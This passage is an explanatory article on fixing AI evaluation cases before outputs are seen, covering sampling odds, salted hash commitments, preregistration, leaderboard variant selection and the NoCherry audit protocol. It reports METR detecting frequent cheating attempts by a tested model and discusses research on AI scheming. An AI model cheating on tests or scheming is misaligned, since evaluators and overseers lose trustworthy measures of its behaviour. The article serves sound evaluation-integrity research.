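# Committing to evaluation cases before seeing AI outputs

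## Why cases must be fixed before the outputs are seen

An evaluation of an AI system scores its outputs on a set of cases, each of which is a test item, a task or a recorded interaction with a user. Readers use the score to judge a larger population, such as every question of a certain kind or every conversation a company's assistant held in a month. This is justified only if nobody chose the cases based on the system's outputs. Committing to evaluation cases means fixing the cases, or the rule for choosing them, before anyone sees the outputs, in a way that outsiders can check later. The methods come from financial auditing, cryptography and experimental science.

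### One run, several failure rates

Suppose a system fails 20 of 200 cases, a failure rate of 10%. Someone who has seen all 200 results and chooses 50 to publish could pick only successes and report no failures. Every published result would be genuine, and a sceptic who repeated those 50 cases would find nothing wrong. A competitor with the same results could publish the 20 failures with 30 successes and report a failure rate of 40%.

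Random choice almost never produces the clean version. In a large population with 10% failures, each case drawn at random is a success with probability 0.9, so 50 draws are all successes with probability 0.9^50, about 0.5%. For a draw of 50 from the 200 cases themselves the chance is lower still, because each success drawn leaves fewer successes behind. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the exact formula. If k of n cases are bad and the auditor draws m, the chance of hitting at least one bad case is

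1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With n = 200, k = 20 and m = 50 this comes to 99.8%, so a clean sample turns up about once in 440 draws.

Fifty clean cases are therefore strong evidence against a 10% failure rate if the reader knows they were picked at random, and almost no evidence otherwise. The reader can't tell from the published cases how they were picked. A report that a computer drew them at random helps little, because a computer can make 440 draws in a moment and the chooser can keep the one they prefer.

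An honest random sample estimates a failure rate well but can easily miss a rare disaster. If the system had failed only 2 of the 200 cases, a random 50 would miss both of them 56% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of a draw that includes each case with probability 10%. It catches at least one of fifty bad cases more than 99% of the time, but it catches a lone bad case only 10% of the time.

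### Who can bend the choice

An evaluator who favours one system can write questions that suit it. To guard against this, *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes PeerBench, a scheme in which evaluators must commit to their test sets in advance and risk a financial penalty and a loss of reputation if their scores diverge from everyone else's. Comparing scores is a poor check if all the evaluators share a bias.

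The developer is the company or person whose system the evaluator tests, even if they only deploy a system that others built. Developers often have no say over the cases, but they can fit the system to cases they already know. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) played a dishonest developer who sees the audit data in advance. They trained a model that passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored under 30% on fresh cases from the same distribution. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed exams for language models, warns that teams can try many variants in private and submit only the best, which is a milder version of the same problem and needs no trickery.

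The system being tested can also affect which cases get scored. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating attempts at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated on the same test software, and the result depended on how it counted them. METR's standard rule treats these attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to the news site R&D World. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Under the discarding rule, the model's behaviour determined which cases stayed in the sample,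 whether or not the model intended this.

### Six steps and five guarantees

An evaluation runs through six steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

| Step | What can go wrong | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Population: someone says which cases the score should speak for | Awkward cases never enter the records | Right population |
| List: the evaluator or the holder of the data writes down the cases | Someone adds, drops or edits cases later | Unchanged list |
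| Draw: a rule picks cases from the list | Someone steers the draw, or repeats it until it suits | Fair draw |
| Outputs: the system answers | The system or its developer has met the cases before | Unseen cases |
| Adjudication: a grader decides what counts as success or failure | The grading rule shifts with the results | None of the five |
| Report: the evaluator publishes | Bad cases or whole runs go missing | Full reporting |

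None of the five guarantees covers adjudication. The METR figures show that even if all five held, the horizon could be anywhere from 11 hours to over 270. Publishing the grading rule beforehand reduces the room for argument but does not eliminate it, since METR had a standard rule and still did not trust the resulting number.

The Educated Guesswork blog post *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* describes how a tax authority can prove that it picks people by chance. Before the starting number (the seed) can be known, the authority publishes the list of taxpayers in a fixed order, the algorithm that turns the seed into selections, and the method for obtaining the seed. Once the seed is known, even correcting an honest mistake in the list is suspect, because someone who had spotted the mistake earlier could have waited for the outcome before deciding whether to mention it.

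When the cases are recorded interactions, the order in the table changes because the outputs exist before anyone lists the cases. Nobody who influences the list, or how cases are drawn from it, should then be able to use those outputs.

Full reporting has to cover cases that nobody can examine. US financial auditors have a rule for these in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They consider whether their conclusion would still hold if every item they couldn't examine were wrong, and look for other evidence if it would not. If 45 of 50 sampled cases are clean and the logs for the other 5 are missing, the sample's failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. An evaluator who leaves out those 5 and reports "45 out of 45" is giving only the most favorable figure.

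### Hashes, salts and commitments

Publishing the full list shows that nobody changed it, but also lets developers train on the cases. An evaluator can avoid this by first publishing only a cryptographic hash of the list, which is a short fingerprint of a file, computed so that finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one comma gives an unrelated result. If the evaluator publishes the hash of a test set today and the test set itself next year, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the two match.

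A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden content, so that its owner can reveal the content later and others can check that it matches. The commitment must be binding, meaning the owner cannot change the content afterwards and still match the published value. It must also be hiding, meaning the published value does not give the content away.

A plain hash is binding, but it hides only what an outsider cannot guess. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the correct answer to a yes/no question, an outsider can hash both "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Brown University's *Not concealing*, a page of course notes from 1996, describes this attack on a secret that is either 0 or 1, and points out that a larger range is little protection if the outsider knows which values are likely. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for benchmarks that carry hashed answers to questions about dual-use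 research, concedes that an attacker could work through a list of common chemicals. It proposes a deliberately slow hash function, which makes each guess slower. That deters someone with a billion candidates to try, but it doesn't protect a yes/no answer.

The better fix is a salt, which is random data that the evaluator adds to the content before hashing and keeps secret until the commitment is opened. The evaluator publishes a single hash of the salt and "yes" combined. Karamuk and colleagues give each case its own 32-byte salt, so an outsider would have to guess the right salt among 2^256 possibilities as well as the answer. To open the commitment, the evaluator releases the salt and the content.

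A commitment's hash carries no date, so the evaluator has to publish it where others can confirm when it appeared. The commitment does not force anyone to reveal the cases or show that the cases are good. Salts also make it possible to hide duplicates. Educated Guesswork describes a tax authority that enters one person many times under different salts, which raises that person's chance of an audit while every entry looks distinct from outside. An evaluator could pad a secret list with copies of one easy case in the same way.

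### The four safeguards

**Random audit sampling** is meant to select items fairly. The PCAOB tells auditors that every item in the population should have a chance of being selected. Outsiders can trust the draw only if the random seed comes from a source that no interested party controls, such as dice thrown in public, lottery results or a randomness beacon (a public service that publishes unpredictable values on a schedule). Sampling also suits private test sets, because the owner can reveal a few cases for inspection and keep the rest secret.

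**Hash commitments** are meant to ensure that the list of cases stays unchanged. They also indirectly help ensure that the cases are unseen, because they let the evaluator keep the cases secret without asking for blind trust. A hash covers only what goes into it. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, publishes one SHA-256 value that fixes the parameters of its 1,200 test cases and further values that fix their wording and the grading program. With the first value alone, every question could have been reworded. A hash also can't stop a leak. PeerBench keeps its test sets private until a round ends, but *Benchmarking is Broken* states that this keeps them out of training only if the evaluator who holds them is honest.

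In **preregistration**, researchers publish the cases or the rule for choosing them, the measures and the analysis before they collect data. The aim is full reporting and, when the plan names the cases, an unchanged list. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generation system, supports preregistration because researchers who get a disappointing result can keep altering the system, the dataset, the criteria or the exclusions until they get a better one. The study fixed the dataset, criteria and exclusions in advance, capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, also asks evaluators to register their decision criteria before the run and to document departures from them.

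Software can enforce part of such a plan. For *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks, the researchers listed every saved model they would report and wrote down how they would interpret each outcome. Their tool opened the test data only for models on that list and would not run again after an interruption. Outsiders still rely on the researchers' word that they used the tool as described. Researchers can also write a plan too late for it to be of much use, because trials with AI systems are easy to run beforehand. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a researcher who tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that gave the expected pattern, so its template includes a section for the history of pilot runs.

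Registering a plan for systems that do not exist yet is one way to rule out peeking at their outputs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, then ran the plan on six models released after that date. Nobody could therefore have chosen the cases to suit those models' outputs. The registration does not establish whether a later developer trained on the same datasets.

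**Canary strings** are meant to provide that guarantee. A canary string is a unique random text that the evaluator places in the test files. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it, and others can test a finished model for signs that it learned the string. Every case in *MedPhysBench* includes one. The string keeps cases out of training data only if developers filter for it, and the filter misses any copy of a case that has lost the string.

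### When the system shapes the population

None of the four safeguards ensures that the cases come from the right population. The PCAOB warns auditors that sampling the recorded items in an account cannot reveal omitted ones, and suggests sampling from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales. In the taxpayer scheme, the authority can spare a friend by leaving the friend's name off the hidden list, and Educated Guesswork offers no simple fix. Karamuk and colleagues state the same limit for their own protocol. Its guarantees cover the committed cases, but outside procedures must establish that those are the right ones.

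With an AI system, the gap can appear even if no record is false or deleted. In the 200-case example, the company deploying the system might send the 15 hardest requests to human staff before the system answers. If those requests would have produced 15 of the 20 failures, the log now holds 185 cases and 5 failures, a rate of 2.7%. An evaluator who commits to this log, draws from it by public randomness and reports every case drawn can honestly estimate the 2.7% rate. That rate is accurate for the service as the company runs it but misleading for the system on its own. Users can have the same effect if they stop bringing tasks that went badly, and so can the system if its answers influence what people ask next. Evaluators should therefore ask what each safeguard still guarantees when the developer or the system has influenced which cases exist to be drawn.

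## What can be gained by choosing cases afterwards

Researchers have measured how much choosing the cases afterwards can change a result. The clearest figures come from research on time series, which are sequences of measurements such as monthly sales. Researchers in this field choose which public datasets to test their new methods on. Each dataset holds many cases, so choosing a dataset means choosing many cases at once.

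*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about one collection of such datasets, includes a deliberately bad method that throws away the first quarter of each series before comparing two of them. Results on the full collection confirm that this is pointless, but the method beats the standard one on all twenty datasets picked to favor it.

### Thirteen methods and four datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, counted how many forecasting methods could benefit if the datasets were chosen afterwards. They ran seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks on a shared pool of datasets. They describe thirteen datasets, although their summary table has fourteen rows. They ranked the methods by average percentage error on subsets of the pool and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest. With thirteen datasets,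 there are 715 ways to choose four.

With four datasets, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could be presented as the best, and ten (77%) as among the top three. Roque and colleagues chose four because it is the number most studies report. With three datasets, seven methods could be presented as the best and twelve as among the top three.

Adding datasets helps, but slowly. Going from three to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, according to Roque and colleagues. With six, 77% of methods could still be shown in the top three. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet came out best on at least one set of six. ETS, a classical exponential smoothing method, was much steadier and shared the best median rank, but still came twelfth on one dataset.

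These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, not how many researchers do it or how often an honest choice of four datasets would mislead. If the researcher must name the four datasets before running anything, only one method can win (barring ties), whereas any of six could win when the datasets were chosen afterwards. That winner may still be the wrong one for the wider population. The researcher may also know from earlier papers which public datasets suit their method, and a commitment doesn't stop them from naming those.

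Inspecting the chosen cases is not a reliable way to tell whether they mislead. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that in fairness audits, a sample picked by the audited party can look representative and still mislead.

### The best of N noisy scores

Choosing afterwards can also raise the published score when every option is equally good. Suppose a developer runs the same system N times, each time on a fresh random set of cases, and publishes the best score. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score falls below x. The best of N falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the best score is higher on average than a single score.

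If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is σ times a number that depends only on N. The table applies this to a system with a true success rate of 50%, for which σ is 5 percentage points on a test of 100 cases and about 1.6 points on a test of 1,000.

| Runs (N) | Average gain, in units of σ | Best score, 100 cases | Best score, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
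| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 61.2% | 53.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten runs. Larger tests reduce the gain, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so a test with ten times as many cases still leaves about a third of it. The same calculation applies when someone secretly redraws a random sample until they get one they like, or when a medical researcher decides after a trial which outcome to report.

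A fixed list of cases reduces the gain without removing it. If different versions of a system all answer the same list, an unusually easy list raises all their scores together, so the developer can't exploit that luck by choosing between versions. But each version also has some luck of its own, and the developer can still run 27 versions on a committed, unchanged list and publish the highest score. When the correlation between the scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

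### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Something close to this happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which infers strength from pairwise contests. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

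Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased models under code names on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published only the one they preferred. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. They collected 5,864 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all before the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for images had another 16 variants from Meta. Some of the attributions rest on little evidence, because a few of the 27 variants named their maker only a handful of times and one did so only once. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants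 then made one model public, which ranked second.

To measure how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one of Cohere's own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, so a developer who could hide the lower score would have moved up four places through luck alone. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both pairs the margins of error overlap, so neither gap proves a difference in quality.

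They also simulated a developer with many variants. In the main text and the appendix, testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. The summary at the start of the same chapter is inconsistent with this, giving about 100 points for only 10 variants. Only the 50-point figure has a worked derivation.

The derivation separates luck from real differences. With N variants, Singh and colleagues put the expected gain at

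√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N),

where σ_true is how much the variants differ in actual strength and σ_noise is the random error in each score. After 3,000 votes the random error is about 6.3 points. Fifty identical variants would therefore yield a gain of 17.7 points. The factor √(2 ln N) runs high for small N, and the exact factor from the table above gives about 14. If the variants also differ in true strength by a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives a gain of more than 50. Extra votes shrink the random error but leave the true differences in place.

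Besides picking a lucky score, a developer who privately tests many variants can learn what voters tend to ask, because each variant collects prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues saw their share of prompts rise from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

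### What the operators answered

The leaderboard's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), rejected much of this. It estimated the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes and argued that the gain vanishes as new votes come in. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so gains on it are not evidence about the leaderboard itself.

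Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticized a version of the simulation in which 20 variants gained 100 points. It argued that the size of this gain came entirely from an arbitrary assumption about the spread of the variants' scores. It also argued that the simulation confused picking a model that is really better, which is what a benchmark is for, with profiting from random error, which fades.

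The two sides give similar estimates of the gain from luck alone. For 50 identical variants, the operators get 11 points and the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7, with the exact calculation in between. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning less than 52% of votes. The two sides disagree mainly about the rest of the gain, which comes from finding a variant that voters do prefer.

The operators have a good case when readers use the leaderboard to judge how strong one model is. If the developer releases the exact variant that won, and new votes replace the old ones, the score describes that model fairly. Their case is weaker when readers compare developers, because rank then partly reflects how many variants each developer tested. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could pick from several variants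 while the rival submitted one.

The argument also depends on the tested model being the released one, which was in doubt with Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human voters. The operators then added the publicly available version separately and promised to update their rules.

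### The rules since then

LMArena's policy of 8 September 2025 explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants before release (LMArena, 2025). In their reply, the operators had said that the practice was never secret, because they had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. They also promised to state the permission explicitly in future, which suggests that the older text was unclear.

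Ten days later, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking some leaderboard scores as "preliminary". A score gets this label if the operators tested the model anonymously before its release, and keeps it until enough new votes arrive. The operators had first proposed a narrower rule, which would have required 2,000 new votes for any model whose developer had tested more than ten in parallel. The rule they adopted covers every anonymously tested model but does not specify how many votes are enough.

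New votes remove all of a model's lucky gain if the operators count only those votes. If they instead add 3,000 new votes to the 3,000 on which the model won its place, about half of the gain remains.

By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had added rules for models that developers offer on the site shortly before release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release, and the operators remove the model if the two differ. Under the same policy, full reporting applies only to public models, whose testing cannot be stopped once it begins and whose scores will appear.

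The terms for unreleased models are still looser. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* currently lets a developer test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during the test. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently and for a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. The practice is also common. In a post for its second anniversary, LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

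Committing to the cases would not have closed this gap, because the choice was among models and runs. Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of prompts, since visitors write them, but Meta could have tested 27 variants just as freely on a hashed list. Preventing that selection would require the developer to name the model before the test or the operators to publish every result.

### How much of a ranking survives

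Hidden variants matter less when a ranking is already imprecise. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) takes the 27 variants as a reference point and examines how many hidden attempts it would take to make a claim unconvincing. It covers 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different ranking that uses fixed test questions. Only three of the gaps were large enough to count as real, even before correcting for hidden attempts. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, far too small to rank one model above the other.

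The few gaps that are clear can stop being clear once hidden attempts are counted. A common threshold for a single comparison is 1.64 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. If the developer had picked the best of 27 independent attempts, the gap would need to be about 2.9 standard errors for the same confidence. Variants of one model usually make similar mistakes, so the right threshold is somewhere between 1.64 and 2.9.

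Even without hidden attempts, the top scores on a leaderboard tend to overstate how good those models are, because ranking by a noisy score favours lucky models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that estimates this effect by repeatedly resampling the test tasks. The method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can adjust for luck among the listed models but can't account for variants that a developer tried and never listed.

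### Choosing the failures

Evaluators can select cases too, and they may have reasons to pick the alarming ones. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raise this worry about research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers did not intend. They compare this work with 1970s research on whether apes could learn human language. They say the ape researchers attributed human traits to the apes too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

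An anecdote omits the number of runs it was picked from. Suppose a system behaves deceptively in one out of every 1,000 runs of some scenario. An evaluator who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one deceptive run, and after 5,000 runs the chance is over 99%. The resulting transcript would look the same as one from a system that deceives in half its runs.

A single genuine transcript is enough to show that a system is capable of a behaviour such as scheming. For a dangerous behaviour that may be what matters most, so an evaluator has good reason to search hard and rewrite the scenario until the behaviour appears. But a transcript found this way does not show that scheming is common, or that one system schemes more than another. To support those claims, the evaluator has to choose the scenarios and the number of runs beforehand and report the uneventful runs along with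 the striking ones.

Choosing cases fairly would still not resolve the complaint about attributing human traits to AI systems, because that complaint is about how people interpret the cases. Two people can read the same transcript and disagree over whether the system was scheming or following a badly worded instruction.

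## A private test set sampled by public randomness

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 test questions and keeps them secret so that no developer can train on them. Readers who see only the scores can't judge the questions. A published hash would show that the file has not changed, but not that its answers are correct. The evaluator may also have hashed ten versions of the file, planning to use whichever suits them. If the evaluator releases 20 questions as a sample, readers can't use a single hash of the whole file to check that the 20 came from it, and they have no evidence that the 20 are typical.

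The evaluator can do better by hashing each case separately and using public randomness to choose which ones to reveal. Karamuk and colleagues built the NoCherry protocol on this idea. An earlier proposal, *Hashmarks*, shows why hashes alone are not enough.

### Hashed answers and guessing

Under *Hashmarks*, experts write questions about dangerous research with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash each answer together with its question. They send the questions and hashes to a coordinator, who passes only the questions to the other experts. Those experts answer what they can and hash their answers the same way. The coordinator can then check that experts agree by comparing hashes, without reading any answers. The coordinator drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes differ, then publishes the remaining questions with their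 hashed answers.

A developer can ask a model the questions, hash its answers and see which hashes match. An answer matches only if every character is the same.

The question serves as a public salt, which stops attackers from preparing one table of hashed guesses for all questions, but not from attacking one question at a time. The main defence is the slow hash function. With one configuration that *Hashmarks* describes, a processor core computes about one hash per minute. At that speed, a list of 10,000 chemicals takes a week on one core and under two hours on a hundred cores, while a billion candidates would take one core about 1,900 years. An attacker can shorten the search by asking a mediocre language model for its hundred most likely answers and trying those first, and the protocol has no further defence against this.

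The proposal also requires outsiders to trust the developer and the experts. A developer who runs the test privately can claim any score. Outsiders can read the questions but not the answers, so they have to trust the experts that the answers are right.

*Benchmarking is Broken* sketched a way for outsiders to inspect parts of a private test. On its PeerBench platform, a contributor commits to a test and its scoring program, and public randomness determines which parts reviewers see. Reviewers receive those parts in a form that is hard to copy, such as images, check them against the commitment, and rerun the scoring. Once the test is retired, the platform publishes the whole test and the models' answers. Glinka and Wolff, who co-wrote the paper, later worked out the audit step in detail with Karamuk in NoCherry.

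### How the draw works

The holder of the test set, who is usually the evaluator, first computes a hash h_i of each case and draws a secret 32-byte salt s_i for it. The value that goes on the list for case i is

c_i = SHA-256(tag ‖ s_i ‖ h_i),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end and the tag is a fixed label that keeps these hashes separate from others in the protocol. Because every case has its own value and its own salt, the holder can open one case without exposing the rest.

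The holder then writes a document containing the list of values, the number of cases, the share to reveal and the method of drawing. The document also names a randomness beacon and an anchor round, which is the beacon's current round at signing. The holder signs the document, and its hash identifies the commitment.

NoCherry uses the version of a beacon called drand that emits a new random value every three seconds. Independent computers each hold a share of a secret key. In every round they sign a message with their shares, combine the results into one signature and hash it to get the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the operators can't produce several and choose among them. They could learn a value early only if enough of them colluded.

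Next, the holder sends the signed document to several servers, each run by a different operator. The servers receive the hashes but not the cases. Each server records the arrival time on its own clock and accepts the document only if the value that will decide the draw does not exist yet. That value always comes from the second round after the anchor.

Suppose the anchor round appears at 12:00:00 and the deciding value at 12:00:06. Servers stop accepting the document at 12:00:05 to allow for clocks up to a second off. A holder who signs at 12:00:01 has four seconds to reach every server. A server that receives the document too late must refuse it rather than switch to a later round.

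The anchor is needed because the servers don't communicate with each other. If each one used the next round after the document arrived, small network delays would lead them to use different rounds. Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three servers and the live beacon. When arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers chose different rounds in half of the trials. This happened in 211 trials overall, and in 208 of those the two rounds also gave different samples, so there was no single set of cases that the holder had to reveal. With the anchor, servers that accepted the same submission always used the same round, across all 807 accepted submissions.

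At 12:00:06 anyone who has the document can compute the sample. In the protocol's batch mode, the beacon value and the document's hash together seed a shuffle that picks an exact number of cases, such as 100 out of 1,000. In per-item mode, each case gets its own pseudorandom number and enters the sample if that number falls below a threshold. This mode suits a holder who registers cases one at a time, though the sample size varies a little.

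Each server signs a receipt that records the document, its arrival time, the beacon value and the chosen cases. The holder then releases the chosen cases with their salts. Anyone can recompute the draw and check each case against its value on the list, without contacting a server. The holder may release extra cases, but the reveal lists them separately so nobody mistakes them for part of the random sample.

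If the holder doesn't release a chosen case, the audit fails, so the holder gains nothing by losing an embarrassing file. A holder who puts a meaningless value on the list, intending to write the case later, also fails the audit if the draw picks that value.

For 100,000 cases, a laptop needs about 0.2 seconds to prepare the commitment and between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds to check a receipt.

### What the holder cannot do alone

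NoCherry assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that nobody can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash or forge a signature, and that the keyed hash that turns the beacon value into a sample behaves like a random function. It also assumes that any group of colluding beacon operators is too small to produce a value early.

The remaining assumption is that at least one of the servers required to sign is honest. A holder who waits until the beacon value is public can try many versions of the list until one gives a clean sample. To use that list, they need a server to sign a receipt with a false, earlier time, and a single receipt would not reveal the lie. The auditor, meaning anyone who intends to rely on the result, therefore decides beforehand which servers must sign and demands a receipt from all of them. The holder would then have to corrupt every server on the auditor's list, so one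 honest server is enough to block the fraud, even if nobody knows which one it is.

Karamuk and colleagues admit that this assumption is close to what the protocol should ideally prove. They suggest two improvements that NoCherry doesn't yet include. If the holder had to sign the anchor round's random value, not just its number, the signature would prove that the document was not signed before that round. An outside timestamping service could show that the document existed before the deciding round. The paper only outlines the arguments for its security claims and does not present these outlines as full proofs.

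Requiring more servers makes collusion harder but also makes honest submissions fail more often. When the holder's software took the anchor from a public relay that often lagged behind, the servers accepted 70% of immediate submissions, and all three accepted in 39 of 70 trials. When the software also consulted its own clock, the servers accepted 97%, and all three accepted in 126 of 140 trials. The remaining failures came from trials in which the researchers delayed the submissions to some servers by several seconds. All these tests ran on a local setup, without real long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart.

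### The chance of catching a bad case

The detection formula given earlier comes from counting the possible samples. Suppose k of the n cases on the list are bad, because the answer is wrong, the case is fabricated or the holder cannot produce it. The draw picks m cases, and every set of m is equally likely. There are C(n, m) such sets, and C(n−k, m) of them consist entirely of good cases. The chance of missing every bad case is therefore C(n−k, m) / C(n, m), and the chance of picking at least one is

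P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m).

With n = 1,000, m = 100 and k = 10, the first bad case has a 900 in 1,000 chance of staying out of the sample. If it does, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on for all ten. The product is about 0.35, so the holder escapes detection about one time in three.

In per-item mode, each bad case independently has a 0.9 probability of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, also about 0.35. The two modes can differ in small sets. If 50 of 100 cases are bad and the sampling rate is 1%, batch mode picks one case and catches a bad one half the time. Per-item mode sometimes picks nothing, so it catches a bad case only 39.5% of the time.

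Sampling a percentage of the list, rather than a fixed number of cases, prevents the holder from hiding bad cases by adding sound ones. Suppose the holder pads the 1,000 cases with 9,000 sound ones to hide the ten bad ones. If the rule is to reveal 10%, the sample grows to 1,000 cases and the chance of catching a bad one stays at 65%. If the rule is to reveal 100 cases, that chance falls to about 10%.

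P is the chance that a bad case enters the sample, and a reviewer still has to recognise it as bad. If reviewers spot only half of the bad cases they see, each bad case in the example has a 5% chance of being found. The holder with ten bad cases then avoids detection about 60% of the time. Holder and reviewers may also disagree about whether an ambiguous question is bad, and the protocol doesn't settle that.

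Revealing more cases improves the odds, but a revealed case can no longer serve as a secret test. Ten separate audits that each reveal a random 10% of the same set would expose about 65% of it. An evaluator who wants frequent audits needs a steady supply of new cases.

### Repeated and abandoned draws

The 35% figure holds only if the holder gets a single draw. A holder could prepare five commitments to the same 1,000 cases, each with new salts. Their hashes differ, so the same beacon value gives each one a different sample. The holder registers all five, waits a few seconds for the beacon value and publishes only a version whose sample contains no bad cases.

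If one draw catches the holder with probability P, all five draws catch the holder with probability P^5, so the holder escapes with probability 1 − P^5. For ten bad cases, this is 1 − 0.653^5, or 0.88. The table gives the chance of escaping when the rule is to reveal 100 of 1,000 cases.

| Bad cases | One draw | Five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
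| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

Even with fifty bad cases, a little over 150 hidden draws would give the holder a 50% chance of a clean sample. The anchor does not prevent this, because all the draws can use the same anchor round.

Hidden draws also weaken the threat of punishment. Karamuk and colleagues consider a holder who cares only about the average payoff and is thinking of including one bad case. If the draw picks each case with probability 10%, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the penalty reaches nine times the gain. With five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

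NoCherry limits retries by giving each audit a name that the holder and auditor agree on before the draw. The name consists of the holder's public key, a label for a series of audits and a sequence number, so one name might identify a company's third audit of its medical questions. Each server accepts only one commitment per name and keeps the name blocked even after deleting the document. If the holder sends one version to the first server and another to the second, the holder can't get a full set of receipts for either version.

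The holder can also try to abandon a draw. They see the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, before the auditor has received anything. If the sample looks bad, they could claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The claim would be believable because submissions sometimes fail.

After the draw, the auditor therefore asks every required server, rather than the holder, which commitment it registered under the agreed name. If any server has one with the holder's signature, the audit uses that commitment, and the holder fails unless they produce all the receipts and all the chosen cases. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has an entry under the old one. A dishonest server can't frame the holder by inventing an entry, because the auditor ignores entries without the holder's signature.

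This rule is hard on honest holders, because if one server registers the commitment and another never receives it, the audit fails and the holder is not allowed to retry. Using a later beacon round for the draw would leave more time to reach every server but lengthen the wait.

The rule protects an auditor only if they insist on one name and query the servers before the servers delete the documents, rather than accepting whatever receipt the holder shows them. A holder can also create a new signing key for each attempt, so somebody has to tie each key to a real organisation and refuse a second key from the same one.

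### Dice and ballots

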